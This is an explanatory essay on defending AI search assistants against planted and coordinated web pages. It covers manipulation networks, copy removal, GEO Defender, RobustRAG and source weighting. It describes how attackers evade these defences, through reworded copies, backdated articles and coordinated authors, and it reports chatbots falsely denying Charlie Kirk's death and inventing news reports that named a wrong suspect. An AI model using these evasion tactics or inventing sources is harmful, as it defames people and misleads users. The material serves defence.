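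In May 2026 Google expanded its written definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The change followed a BBC investigation by Thomas Germain, who had planted the hot dog ranking. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google described the new wording as a clarification of rules it already enforced. If so, those rules didn't stop Germain's page in February. PPC Land, a trade publication, points out that Google has a history of announcing spam rules before it can enforce them at scale.

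The rule on "scaled content abuse" covers large numbers of unoriginal pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, including translated copies and groups of sites that hide the scale of the operation. This comes close to describing the Pravda network. The rule is a poor fit for three pages about a floor layer, because three isn't a large number and software can't easily tell an author's intent from an ordinary-looking article.

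Another rule bans placing material on an established site mainly to borrow its ranking. It exempts wire services, syndicated news and forums. These exemptions keep Google from penalising a great deal of honest news, but they also mean the rule doesn't cover forums such as r/poisonai. Google's policies don't state how many honest pages it demotes by mistake, so the number of true claims lost is unknown.

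### What a real manipulation network looks like

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a commercial network that publishes articles for AI systems to find. They paid a Chinese vendor to promote a company that doesn't exist, then noted which accounts posted the articles. They looked up the other clients those accounts promoted, found more accounts promoting the same clients, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as promoting several clients, sharing article titles with another account, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

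Researchers found a network of 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. Few people follow these accounts. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the median account in the network has nine followers. Yet the network supplied between 4.5% and 20% of the pages that nine AI assistants cited when answering buyers' questions, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages to it. The upper figure includes some honest coverage of the network's clients.

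The promotional articles changed after a national broadcast in China exposed the services behind them in March 2026. Titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% of the promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common. A filter that looked for ranked lists would have missed the articles that a bicycle brand's campaign switched to in early September, which "corrected" misleading rankings and then presented the brand's supposedly real standing.

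Timing and copying were more reliable signs of the network than the articles themselves. Some pairs of accounts regularly posted the same titles on different platforms, a median of 32 minutes apart. Tang and colleagues therefore advise platforms to examine accounts instead of single articles, and advise AI companies not to count pages from one coordinated cluster as independent evidence.

This approach can also flag the wrong accounts. In a sample checked by an annotator, about one in 13 flagged accounts didn't belong to the network. The rule also flagged 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles. The researchers set these outlets aside, but a search engine that blocked every flagged account would have removed the outlets' honest reporting as well.

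The rule would probably miss Marrowfield's enemy. An attacker with one victim has no client list to follow, and can avoid the other signs by writing three different headlines and posting them in different weeks.

### Removing copies before the model reads

If planted pages survive ranking, software can still remove the ones that only repeat each other. Metales and colleagues tested this by grouping copies into chains and showing the model only the earliest report in each.

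Their text-matching method splits each article into overlapping runs of five words. It divides the number of runs that two articles share by the number of distinct runs across both, and links the articles as copies if this ratio is at least 0.6. The method caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited as a newspaper might, by removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. It caught none of 600 rewrites by three language models.

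#### The entity-novelty test

A rewritten article changes the wording but usually keeps the original's names, dates and figures, whereas a reporter who gathers information separately usually adds new ones. The entity-novelty test therefore measures the share of names, numbers and quotations in a later article that do not appear in an earlier one. If that share is below 40%, the software treats the later article as a copy.

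Suppose a planted article about Marrowfield contains ten such items, including a court, a date and a sum of money. A reworded version also has ten items, but only one is new, so it scores 10% and the software removes it. If there had been a real trial, a second reporter in the courtroom might repeat four of the first reporter's items and add six new ones, such as the judge's name and a remark by a victim. That report would score 60%, so the software would keep it.

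The test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 also added invented details, the test caught 74% of the rewrites.

It did much worse on ordinary journalism, recognising only 17% of 63 pairs of real articles that drew on the same source. Journalists who rewrite a press release often add names and figures, which makes the article look independent. If ten newspapers each reworked the same mistaken police statement, most would count as separate sources.

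The test also does not check what an article claims. A page that denies the accusation against Marrowfield would repeat the same court, date and sum. If it added little else, the software could discard the denial as a copy and show the model only the accusation, because the accusation came first.

#### Results on real articles

Metales and colleagues inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detection methods on them. Two models then judged the claims, and the table shows the share each accepted.

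| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two coordinated sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The result for reprints is inflated because the researchers had used text matching to find those groups of reprints, so the software was almost certain to find them again. The result for rewrites doesn't have this problem, and it depends on the entity-novelty test. With text matching alone, phi4 still accepted 67% of the reworded lies.

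Removing copies reduced the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. Repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept both true and false claims, so removing copies made it less likely to accept either. Even when given every report, phi4 accepted only about half of the true claims, so removing copies isn't enough to produce a good fact-checker.

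Removing copies helped less with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tends to accept a single report. In an earlier simulation by the same researchers, the model's acceptance rate for copied lies fell only from 75% to 65%.

An attacker can also try to get past the software by publishing more copies. If the software misses each reprint 8% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten reprints gets through is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. The model would then receive what looked like a second source. For rewrites, at least, the misses were related, because some articles were harder to match than others. When phi4 rewrote each of 20 articles ten times, the entity-novelty test caught all ten rewrites for 85% of the articles, compared with the 54% expected if the misses had been independent.

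#### Why coordinated sources get through

Copy removal made almost no difference to lies from coordinated sources, because there is no copying to detect. Software could merge similar articles more readily, but it would then merge honest reports too. In the simulation, when the share of independent reports wrongly merged rose from 5% to 30%, phi4's acceptance of coordinated lies fell from 58% to 48%, and its acceptance of true claims fell from 49% to 42%.

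Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text at who owns the sources, when they were published and which errors they share. The account histories that Tang and colleagues used could also help, at least against professionals who reuse their accounts. Rewarding a variety of domains or countries is a weaker defence because an attacker can easily fake it.

### Demoting pages written to please a model

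*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEO Defender, which is designed to resist people who rewrite a page so that AI systems will cite it more often, for instance by adding statistics and citations. The defence acts just before the model reads the search results and again while it reads them.

One defence starts with a reranker, a small model that orders the candidate pages so that only the top five reach the answering model. Researchers trained it to place ordinary pages above optimised rewrites. They also gave the answering model written guidance on choosing sources, which another model had drafted by comparing answers that relied on rewritten pages with answers that avoided them.

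The test used five answering models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and 616 cases, each with nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page. The models used the rewritten page as a source in 50.3% of answers without a defence and in 6.2% with GEO Defender. With GEO Defender, they used ordinary pages 94% as much as when no page had been rewritten, compared with 88% without a defence. A fixed warning in the prompt reduced the use of rewritten pages only to 47.0%, and warnings also had weak results in earlier tests.

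The reranker seems to be the more useful half of the defence. On GPT-5.5, it alone cut the use of rewritten pages from 45.5% to 10.1% and kept the use of ordinary pages at 99%. The guidance alone cut the use of rewritten pages to 10.4%, but the use of ordinary pages also fell to 78%, so it worked partly by making the model rely less on every page.

These results provide little evidence about how GEO Defender would handle false accusations, because the rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals. Every "attack" it stopped would have replaced a page with one about as accurate. A plainly written page that falsely calls Marrowfield a fraudster may have none of the features that the reranker demotes, while his own website may have them if he once paid somebody to make it more visible.

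### Training a model to ignore repetition

Developers can also change how the model weighs what it reads. Schuster and colleagues did this with a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They gave an unchanged copy of the model two conflicting tables, each appearing once, and trained a second copy to match its answers when one of the tables was repeated. They also trained the second copy on tables without repetition so that it would keep its original preferences between sources.

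The training examples came from fictional newspapers and private people. The researchers tested the model on conflicts involving government agencies and social media users, which it hadn't seen in training. The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition in these conflicts from 33.2 points to 7.2. When a government table competed with an unsourced one, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

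This is a much larger improvement than prompting alone achieved. But neither of the fictional answers was true, so the study can't show how many true claims the training would lead a model to reject. The training might make a model discount separate reports that agree, as well as repeated text. The tables also repeated information word for word, which copy removal already handles well. The experiment didn't test whether the training helps against reworded or coordinated pages.

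### Weighting sources by reliability

A model that ignores repetition still has to choose which source to rely on. The sources in that experiment were only labels, such as "Civil Registry" followed by an invented place name, and the training preserved the model's reliance on them. Anyone can put such a label at the top of a planted page, so here too a system should judge a source by its verified web address.

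A system can weight sources by their likelihood ratios. Suppose the local paper investigates the rumour and reports that Marrowfield has no conviction, which multiplies the odds in his favour by 5,000. Three unknown sites accuse him, each with the likelihood ratio of 20 from the earlier example. If the system treats the sites as independent, together they multiply the odds against him by 8,000 and outweigh the paper.

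Giving each unknown site less weight only raises the number of sites an attacker needs. A ceiling on their combined weight works better. With the earlier ceiling of 100, which assumed a 1% chance of a campaign, the paper outweighs any number of unknown sites by at least 50 to 1.

Weighting by website can still fail when a respected site lets anyone publish. Tang and colleagues found that AI assistants cited 13 of the 62 accounts that had promoted the relevant clients on Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu, but only 4 of the 391 on Bilibili. Most of this came from Baidu's own assistant, which draws heavily on Baijiahao. The articles benefited from the platform's standing although no editor had reviewed them. Google also generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. This helps a new article in an honest local paper, but also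 someone who gets a false profile onto an established site, as Reboot Online did with Fred Brazeal.

A fixed ranking of sources also penalises individuals who are right. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that always ranked newspapers above individuals would put *Pravda* first. The same rule would give little weight to Marrowfield's denial, even though he knows better than anyone whether he has stood trial.

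### Reading each page separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which limits how much any one page can influence the answer. A model answers the question from each page separately, and the system then combines the results. For multiple-choice questions, it picks the most common answer. For open questions, one version counts the keywords in the separate answers and writes the final answer from the common ones. Another combines the model's next-word predictions from each page.

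Because a planted page affects only one of the separate answers, the researchers could prove that some final answers would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. They tested this mainly with one planted page among ten. On questions about current events, the keyword version with the model Mistral-7B was guaranteed to answer 38% of questions correctly. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for an undefended system. In trials with planted misinformation, the defence cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15%.

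The guarantee depends on honest pages outnumbering planted ones. Suppose a customer asks a yes-or-no question about a well-known person, the system retrieves ten pages, and every honest page leads to the correct answer.

| Planted pages | Honest pages | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Correct answer wins 9 to 1 |
| 4 | 6 | Correct answer wins 6 to 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Tie, so no guarantee |
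| 7 | 3 | False answer wins 7 to 3 |

With seven planted pages, the method returns the lie even though it works as designed. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their measured guarantee fell to zero when half of the pages were bad. They point out that even a person couldn't answer correctly from such results alone.

One planted page about a conviction can be enough to get past the keyword version, even if the other nine pages about Marrowfield are honest. Those nine might be about his flooring business or the charity run, so the model answers "I don't know" for each of them, and the keyword version ignores those answers. Under its settings for short answers, a keyword must then appear in at least 20% of the remaining answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. Only the planted page's answer remains, so all its keywords pass.

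The method can also hide a true conviction. If the customer asks "Who is Tobin Marrowfield?", all ten pages may produce an answer. Under the settings for biographies, a keyword must then appear in at least four of the ten. A conviction reported only by the local paper would probably be left out.

Overall quality fell too. With Mistral-7B and no attack, the keyword version lowered the average score for biographies from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system, depending on the task and version. The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones might lose less quality, but the votes would be counted the same way.

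Copy removal and separate reading should work better together, and Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of bad pages before running their method. If the seven planted pages in the example are copies of one article, removing the duplicates leaves one planted page against three honest ones, and the correct answer wins. If seven coordinated authors wrote the pages separately, the planted answer still wins 7 to 3.

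### Searching for a primary record

The remaining option is to bring in evidence that the attacker didn't write. Dong and colleagues roughly halved the success rate of attacks on one model by making it search nine times, but those searches could return any kind of page. An AI search tool could instead look for a primary record from the body that would have created the information, such as a court or a regulator.

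The network that Tang and colleagues mapped provides some encouraging evidence that a public record can remain visible despite an effort to bury it. A regulator had penalised one of the network's clients, a company that sells stock advice, and the network had published articles defending its clients' reputations. When the researchers asked AI assistants whether the company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the penalty.

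The researchers didn't compare assistants that looked for the record with assistants that didn't, so this wasn't a test of further searching. Only 18% of the 50 answers about this company and one other client cited any of the defensive articles.

The company's situation also differs from Marrowfield's because a regulator had published something true about the company, and the assistants only had to find it. No court has published anything about Marrowfield, so a model that searches court records for his name should find nothing. It would then have to decide whether the empty result means he has no conviction or that it searched the wrong place.

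## What evidence should settle a death, a crime or a statement?

If a model searches court records for Tobin Marrowfield and finds nothing, how strongly that result counts against a conviction depends on how much the search covered. Suppose the customer, after hearing a neighbour's remark, puts the chance of a conviction at 1 in 50, and the search would find a real conviction 80% of the time. Finding nothing cuts the odds to a fifth of what they were, so the probability falls from 2% to about 0.4%. If the planted pages name a court and that court's register has no such case, the empty result is much stronger evidence.

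Court records wouldn't help with a rumour that Marrowfield had died, or with a remark attributed to him. Those claims need other records, which appear at different speeds and people fake in different ways.

### Deaths

The official record of a death is an entry in a civil register, but it can take days or weeks to appear, and search engines rarely index it. Until then the best evidence comes from somebody who would know, such as a relative, a doctor or an employer. In 2017 American media announced the death of the rock musician Tom Petty while he was still alive. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, pointed out that the police had seemed an impeccable source but were only one source and weren't close to the family. It advises getting the news from the family where possible.

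News agencies have similar rules. The Associated Press' *AP News Values and Principles* (2024) requires more than one source when sources are anonymous, except in rare cases, such as when an authoritative figure provides the information.

A well-placed source can confirm the death of the wrong person. In 2015 the French news agency AFP wrongly reported that Martin Bouygues, who ran a large construction and media group, had died. According to The Connexion, a local reporter had called the mayor of a neighbouring village, who confirmed the death and gave a time. The mayor had heard only "Martin" and was talking about a Mr Martin. iMediaEthics' *New Ethics Guidelines for Agence France-Presse* reports that AFP later drew up new editorial standards, partly because of an erroneous story, probably this one.

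Students often learn the simpler check of searching for other news reports. LibreTexts' *Quick checks for other reporting* does this for the death of Maxim Dadashev, a little-known figure, and treats a page of matching results as enough to believe it. This usually works when the results come from real newsrooms, but four national news organisations wrongly reported Gabrielle Giffords's death. It is safer to open the reports and see whom they name as their source.

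Duplicate stories can expose a hoax. In April 2026 a Facebook page reported that an assistant to the country singer Tanya Tucker's management team had died at 30, leaving a three-year-old child. Lead Stories (2026) found nearly identical stories about assistants to other celebrities, several with the same photo, and no news articles about any of the deaths. A system could find such duplicates by searching for the text with the names removed. This search would work less well on fake obituaries with details specific to each victim.

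One of the easiest checks is to look for evidence that the person was alive after the supposed date of death. In 2025 Google's AI Overview gave 20 November 2024 as the date of death of Dave Barry, the American humour columnist, who was still alive. After Barry reported the error, the Overview dropped accurate details of his career but kept the death, according to PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead*. Later it described a dead political activist from Dorchester with the same name. The original error was probably a mix-up between the two men, and one column written by the humorist in 2025 would have exposed it.

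In TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?*, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and You.com all gave acceptable answers about Barry, but the question was easier by then because his complaint was already public.

A search engine can also misread a single accurate page and give one person's date to another. In *Google Killed Me*, Wilentz describes how Google gave her, a living journalist, her father's date of death. Her Wikipedia entry had mentioned his dates near the beginning, and Google attributed them to her.

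### When a true report looks like a hoax

The conservative activist Charlie Kirk died on 10 September 2025 after a gunman shot him at Utah Valley University. The next day, Perplexity's account on X posted that he was "still alive", according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025). X's chatbot Grok described a video of the shooting as satire and Kirk as "fine and active as ever".

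CBS News found a dozen instances of Grok saying, the day after Kirk was killed, that he was alive. In another post, Perplexity's bot called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about the death was fabricated. Futurism reports that Grok eventually said Kirk was dead, citing official statements, but denied it again the next morning.

These denials could have happened without anyone planting false information. S. Shyam Sundar, a professor at Penn State University, told CBS News that chatbots rely on how likely an event seems and might pick up on posts that question a death. A chatbot's training data would also have described Kirk as alive.

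It is reasonable to doubt a report of a death at first. Suppose a well-known man of 31 has a 1 in 500 chance of dying within a year, and a false rumour of his death starts once every ten years. False rumours are then 50 times as common as real deaths, so an unsupported report has about a 2% chance of being true. Suppose also that a real death is always followed by an official statement, but only one false rumour in 10,000 comes with a convincing fake statement. A report with a convincing statement then has about a 99.5% chance of being true.

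The chatbots were still denying Kirk's death after officials had confirmed it. Perplexity's bot had apparently found the White House statement but treated it as doubtful. Checking for the statement on the White House's website would have settled the matter. Perplexity said the bot lacked recent improvements to its technology, and removed it from X. Grok claimed that Kirk was "active as ever", but any such activity dated from before the shooting and couldn't show that he had survived it.

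The harm from each error changes with time. A false report of a death can reach relatives within minutes, while waiting an hour for confirmation usually does readers little harm. By the next day, falsely denying a real death may be more harmful. Conspiracy-minded accounts were already claiming that the video of Kirk's killing was AI-generated, and a chatbot that called him alive gave them something to cite. A false report of Marrowfield's death could lose him work, though he could disprove it by speaking to anyone who called.

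### Crimes

A criminal case passes through several stages, and a record from one stage doesn't prove that the case reached the next.

| Stage | Best record | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | The complaint or the accuser's own statement | Somebody has made the allegation |
| Arrest | A police statement or custody record | Police detained the person |
| Charge | The indictment or charge sheet | A prosecutor or other authority has brought a case |
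| Conviction | The judgment in the court's own records | The person pleaded guilty, or a court found them guilty |
| Acquittal or dismissal | The order that ended the case | The case ended without a conviction |
| Reversal | The appeal court's decision | The earlier conviction no longer stands |

News of an arrest can appear within hours, but a verdict may take years. For most of that time, the accurate answer to "Did he do it?" is the stage the case has reached.

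A system that finds a conviction also has to look for what happened afterwards. Newspapers may cover a trial for weeks and give the successful appeal a paragraph, so most pages will support a conviction that no longer stands. Cases can also have different outcomes in different courts, and an answer that mentioned only one would mislead. Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons gives the example of O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of two murders by a criminal jury in 1995 and later found liable for the deaths by a civil court.

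Forgers can invent a court document as easily as an article, so an image of a judgment on an unknown website adds little evidence. The court's own copy is much harder to fake.

The Kirk case also produced false accusations. CBS News identified ten posts in which Grok named the wrong suspect. According to NewsGuard, Grok named a man as the alleged shooter, citing "verified reports" from CNN, The New York Times and Fox News. None of those outlets had named him as the shooter. He was a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto and was there at the time of the shooting.

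Google's AI Overview made a different mistake when it identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the FBI's person of interest. The questioner was at the event, so matching his name and location wouldn't have caught the error. The system also needed to check his role, because accurate reports of a crime name witnesses, victims, lawyers and judges as well as suspects.

### Is it the same person?

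A real conviction becomes a false accusation when a system attaches it to the wrong person. The Google summary that led to the cancellation of a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac also placed him on Canada's national sex offender registry, according to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*. The man it had confused him with was from Newfoundland, according to Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*. MacIsaac is from Cape Breton in Nova Scotia, so comparing their home provinces should have raised doubt about the match.

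MacIsaac's real record shows how exact an answer has to be. In 2001 a judge gave him an absolute discharge for possessing marijuana. Under Canadian law an absolute discharge is a finding of guilt without a conviction, so even saying he was "convicted of drug possession" would have been false. He sued Google in February 2026 and ended the case in July, according to 105.9 The Region (2026).

A matching name proves less when more people share it. Suppose 40 men have the same name and a court has convicted one of them. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that any particular one is the convicted man is 2.5%.

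| What matches the court record | Chance that it is the right man |
|---|---|
| Name only | 2.5% |
| Name and year of birth | about 59% |
| Name and full date of birth | about 99.8% |

US federal court rules generally keep the day and month of birth out of public filings, so a system often needs another detail, such as a middle name or home town, to match a person to a court record. Marrowfield's customer probably doesn't know his date of birth, but does know his trade and town. If a system finds a birth date, it can use it to check the match without including it in the answer.

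### Burying a true record

Some people manipulate search results to hide real convictions. Tani (2026) reports in *New emails show how Epstein used the media to rehab his reputation* that by 2013 the financier Jeffrey Epstein was using search engine optimisation and his media contacts to make his conviction for soliciting a minor for prostitution harder to find on Google. According to TribLive, his team ran networks of fake Wikipedia accounts, and created sham websites and fictitious people solely to fool search algorithms.

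The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reports that editors with apparent links to Epstein campaigned to remove his conviction from his Wikipedia article, and that this may have kept the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from turning down his donations. If so, MIT would have been in a similar position to a customer who pays a tradesman a deposit because a chatbot failed to mention his real fraud conviction.

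The Spanish firm Eliminalia sold this kind of concealment as a service. Rappler's *The Gravediggers* describes a leak that covered around 1,500 current and former clients. They included a doctor who had been convicted of homicide and had reportedly run a torture centre during Chile's dictatorship. Forbidden Stories' *The Gravediggers* reports that one client in Mexico asked the firm to get 13 news articles removed. According to OCCRP's *Eliminalia*, the firm used copyright and privacy laws to intimidate journalists, manipulated search engines and published fake news.

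Qurium, a group that protects independent media websites, investigated Eliminalia's technical methods. Its *How a K-POP artist made us go down the CMG rabbit hole* (2023) counted 600 fake news sites that pushed unwelcome reports down Google's results. Its *Dark Ops Undercovered* found that Eliminalia had also copied genuine articles, backdated the copies to make the originals look plagiarised, and filed copyright complaints.

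Backdating could also defeat the copy-removal method that Metales and colleagues tested, which keeps only the earliest report in each chain. If the software relied on the date on the page, it would keep the backdated copy and discard the journalist's original. Qurium found that hundreds of Eliminalia's sites copied news automatically but skipped stories that clients disliked, so a site could look like a normal newspaper and still omit a client's conviction.

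Even a genuine court order can mislead. Fortune (2016) describes more than 25 suspicious lawsuits over news stories and blog posts about subjects such as sexual assault and shady business practices. A lawyer sent the resulting injunctions to Google to have the pages removed from its results. In a couple of cases, the supposed libel was a bogus reader comment added to a story. Such an order shows that a court granted a request, but not that the journalist was wrong.

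Favorable search results are poor evidence that someone has a clean record. Anyone who pays for articles about their charity work will get them, and a convicted person has more reason to pay. The court's or regulator's own record is better evidence. A missing article doesn't prove manipulation, though, because some countries let people hide old convictions after enough time has passed.

### Statements

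The best evidence of a public statement is a complete recording, or a full transcript from a reliable body. Reuters (2012) tells its staff that no source is better than a Reuters reporter or camera at the event. A recording of a speech may be online immediately, and an official transcript may follow within hours or days, but a private remark may never have either. In that case, a system can report who claims to have heard the remark but may be unable to establish whether the person said it.

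Cutting a quotation short can change its meaning. Suppose Marrowfield tells a local paper, "I'm a fraud if this floor lifts within ten years," and a hostile page quotes him as saying "I'm a fraud." Those words are in the recording of the interview, so a word-for-word comparison would accept the quotation. The system has to read the whole sentence, and often the question that prompted it.

Honest broadcasters edit recordings too. Associated Press' *Telling the Story* allows staff to shorten overly long pauses with a manager's permission, and to improve the sound with standard processing as long as it doesn't conceal, remove or otherwise alter the content. So an edited clip isn't necessarily misleading, but it can't show what came before or after it.

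**Synthetic recordings.** After Kirk's death, a Facebook video appeared to show him delivering a message he had recorded in case somebody killed him. AAP FactCheck's *Posthumous Charlie Kirk video is an AI-generated fake* identified it as fabricated. A search-augmented model might receive only a transcript of such a video, without any odd lip movements or flat intonation that could arouse suspicion. It is more useful to check where the recording first appeared and whether the speaker's own organisation published it.

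Some fabrications don't involve a recording. In *False claims about Charlie Kirk and family fly after campus killing*, Dirga (2025) examined widely shared false claims that Kirk's widow had announced a pregnancy. When a living public figure supposedly makes a major announcement, a system should expect to find it on their verified account or in a report that identifies where they made it.

**Imitated news outlets.** Qurium found that Eliminalia used at least four domains imitating news media to get search engines to remove material by the investigative sites Maka Angola and The Elephant. One domain had a name much like Maka Angola's. A false quotation on such a site appears under the real outlet's logo but at a different web address. No one has identified an imitation site behind Grok's accusation against the retired banker, and the chatbot may have invented the reports it credited to CNN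 and the other outlets. Searching the real outlet's website would catch both false quotations and invented reports, unless the outlet had deleted the story or put it behind a paywall.

The opposite error is to call a real recording fake. AI makes it easier to dismiss authentic footage, an effect NewsGuard calls the "liar's dividend". Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed several videos of Kirk's shooting and found no evidence of manipulation. Separate recordings from different phones are good evidence because a forger would have to make them all agree. AFP's *How we work* similarly requires at least two independent sources to verify the central claim of a fact-check.

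A candidate can lose votes over a false quotation before anyone finds the full speech. But if a system treats every disputed recording as doubtful, a politician can avoid answering for a real statement just by disputing it. The answer should include the speaker's denial, though it usually proves little, because people deny both false quotations and embarrassing true ones.

A verified statement proves only that the person said it, not that it is true. For example, the Oregon man accused of posing as a 49ers player did post about being one.

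### Wikipedia's rules on living people

Wikipedia's volunteers have dealt with false claims about real people for two decades. On 26 May 2005, an anonymous editor created an article about John Seigenthaler, an American journalist who had been an aide to Robert Kennedy. It falsely stated that he had briefly been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Three days later, a volunteer corrected a spelling mistake in the article but did not remove the accusation.

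The article stayed up for about four months, and two sites that copied Wikipedia kept the accusation up for three weeks after Wikipedia hid it. The author, an operations manager at a Nashville delivery company, said he wrote it as a joke for a colleague. *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?* explains that the hoax led to Wikipedia's policy on living people, adopted that December.

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy tells editors to remove contentious material immediately if it has no source or a poor one, even if it is flattering. Editors can't use blogs or social media posts about somebody unless that person wrote them. Even then, the material mustn't be unduly self-serving, which should rule out Thomas Germain's hot dog title. An allegation against a public figure needs multiple reliable sources, and the article must present it as an allegation and include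 any denial. If somebody is relatively unknown, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion of a crime unless that person has been convicted.

Article titles follow the same approach. Editors changed "Killing of George Floyd" to "Murder of George Floyd" only after a jury convicted Derek Chauvin. The article on Kirk's shooting appeared moments afterward, and its title went from "Shooting of" to "Killing of" to "Assassination of". Editors made the last change without waiting for a conviction because they treated "assassination" as a description that reliable sources used, not as a legal finding.

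The policy presumes that anyone born within the past 115 years is alive until a reliable source confirms their death. This would be a good default for a chatbot. It would have protected Barry if the system had also checked that any reported death was his. It wouldn't justify the denials of Kirk's death, because reliable sources had confirmed it.

#### What a chatbot can borrow

A system can apply some of these rules in seconds. It can recognise a personal blog, require a better source for an accusation, and avoid reporting an arrest as a conviction. Wikipedia also bans editors from combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of the sources states. That rule would have excluded the summary about MacIsaac, which combined the musician's biography with another man's crimes.

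Other decisions depend on people checking each other's work. By the time *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?* went online, 207 accounts had made 1,020 edits to the article on the killing of Renée Good in Minneapolis in 2026, and editors had renamed it twice in about 36 hours. The archived debate over the word "assassination" in the Kirk article has 584 comments. A chatbot's answer is private, so no second editor sees it. A developer could have another model review it, but two models that read the same planted pages may make the same mistake.

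The policy conflicts with the advice to search primary records, because it forbids editors to use trial transcripts and other court records to support claims about living people. The rule is sensible because an amateur can easily match a record to the wrong person or misread what the court decided, and a professional reporter is supposed to have checked both. But no reporter has written about Marrowfield, so a chatbot that followed this rule would have to ignore the best evidence available.

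A sensible compromise is to let the system use court records to check an accusation the user has raised, but not to mention old cases when somebody only asks who Marrowfield is. Before affirming a conviction, the system would need to match more than his name and check whether the conviction was later reversed.

The policy also makes it easier to remove a claim than to restore one. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales stated the principle in 2006 as "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information." This protects people like Seigenthaler, but somebody like Epstein could also use it to challenge the sources for a real conviction until mention of it is removed.

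An encyclopedia can usually leave something out with little harm to its readers, and Wikipedia can avoid the problem by having no article on a small-town floor layer. But a chatbot has to give some answer when the customer, who is waiting to pay the deposit, asks whether Marrowfield is a convicted fraudster.

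## How should an answer express doubt about a named person?

The customer about to pay Tobin Marrowfield a deposit wants a yes or a no. The model can give one or express some doubt. How much doubt it should express depends on how likely the accusation is to be true and how much damage a wrong answer would do.

### How sure does the model need to be?

The earlier threshold for repeating a claim can also be written in terms of benefit, because the benefit of warning a customer about a real fraudster is the harm that withholding the warning would do. Let *h* be the harm of asserting an accusation if it is false, and *b* the benefit of asserting it if it is true. If *p* is again the probability that it is true, the model should assert it only when

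*p* > *h*/(*h* + *b*)

Suppose falsely calling Marrowfield a fraudster does fifty times as much harm as a true warning does good. The threshold is then 50/51, or about 98%. A false report that he has retired might do only five times as much harm as a true one does good, so the threshold would be 5/6, or about 83%.

The fraud claim requires ten times as much evidence as the retirement, even though those percentages look close together. The model needs odds of more than 50 to 1 for the fraud claim and 5 to 1 for the retirement. If each claim starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 50,000 for the fraud and 5,000 for the retirement. The honest local paper's report in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 5,000, so it alone wouldn't justify stating flatly that Marrowfield is a convicted fraudster. The model could still say that the paper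 reported the conviction, or look for the court's record.

Nobody can measure *h*/*b* precisely. A developer who chose 20 instead of 50 would get a threshold of 95%. Errors in *p* are a bigger worry, because a model that counts three copies of one report as three independent sources may estimate a *p* above any of these thresholds.

### What the formula leaves out

The value of *b* depends on why the user is asking, and the model often has no information about that. A true warning could save a customer thousands, but it would be of almost no use to someone idly curious about a neighbour. The user may even have planted the pages and be checking whether they worked.

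The threshold can be very low for safety warnings. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to meet a man alone, and a website accuses him of assault. If the benefit of warning her about a real attacker is four times the harm of a false accusation, the threshold falls to 20%. If the probability that the accusation is true is 25%, a model following the formula would state it as fact even though it is probably false.

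She can protect herself without that assertion. The model can suggest meeting in a public place and telling a friend where she is going, which is good advice whether or not the accusation is true. Marrowfield's customer can pay in stages and phone two of Marrowfield's other recent customers, which would also help against a fraudster who has never been convicted.

The formula also treats each answer separately, even though planted pages can give the same false answer to everyone who looks Marrowfield up. He can survive losing one customer, but losing all of them for a year would probably put him out of business.

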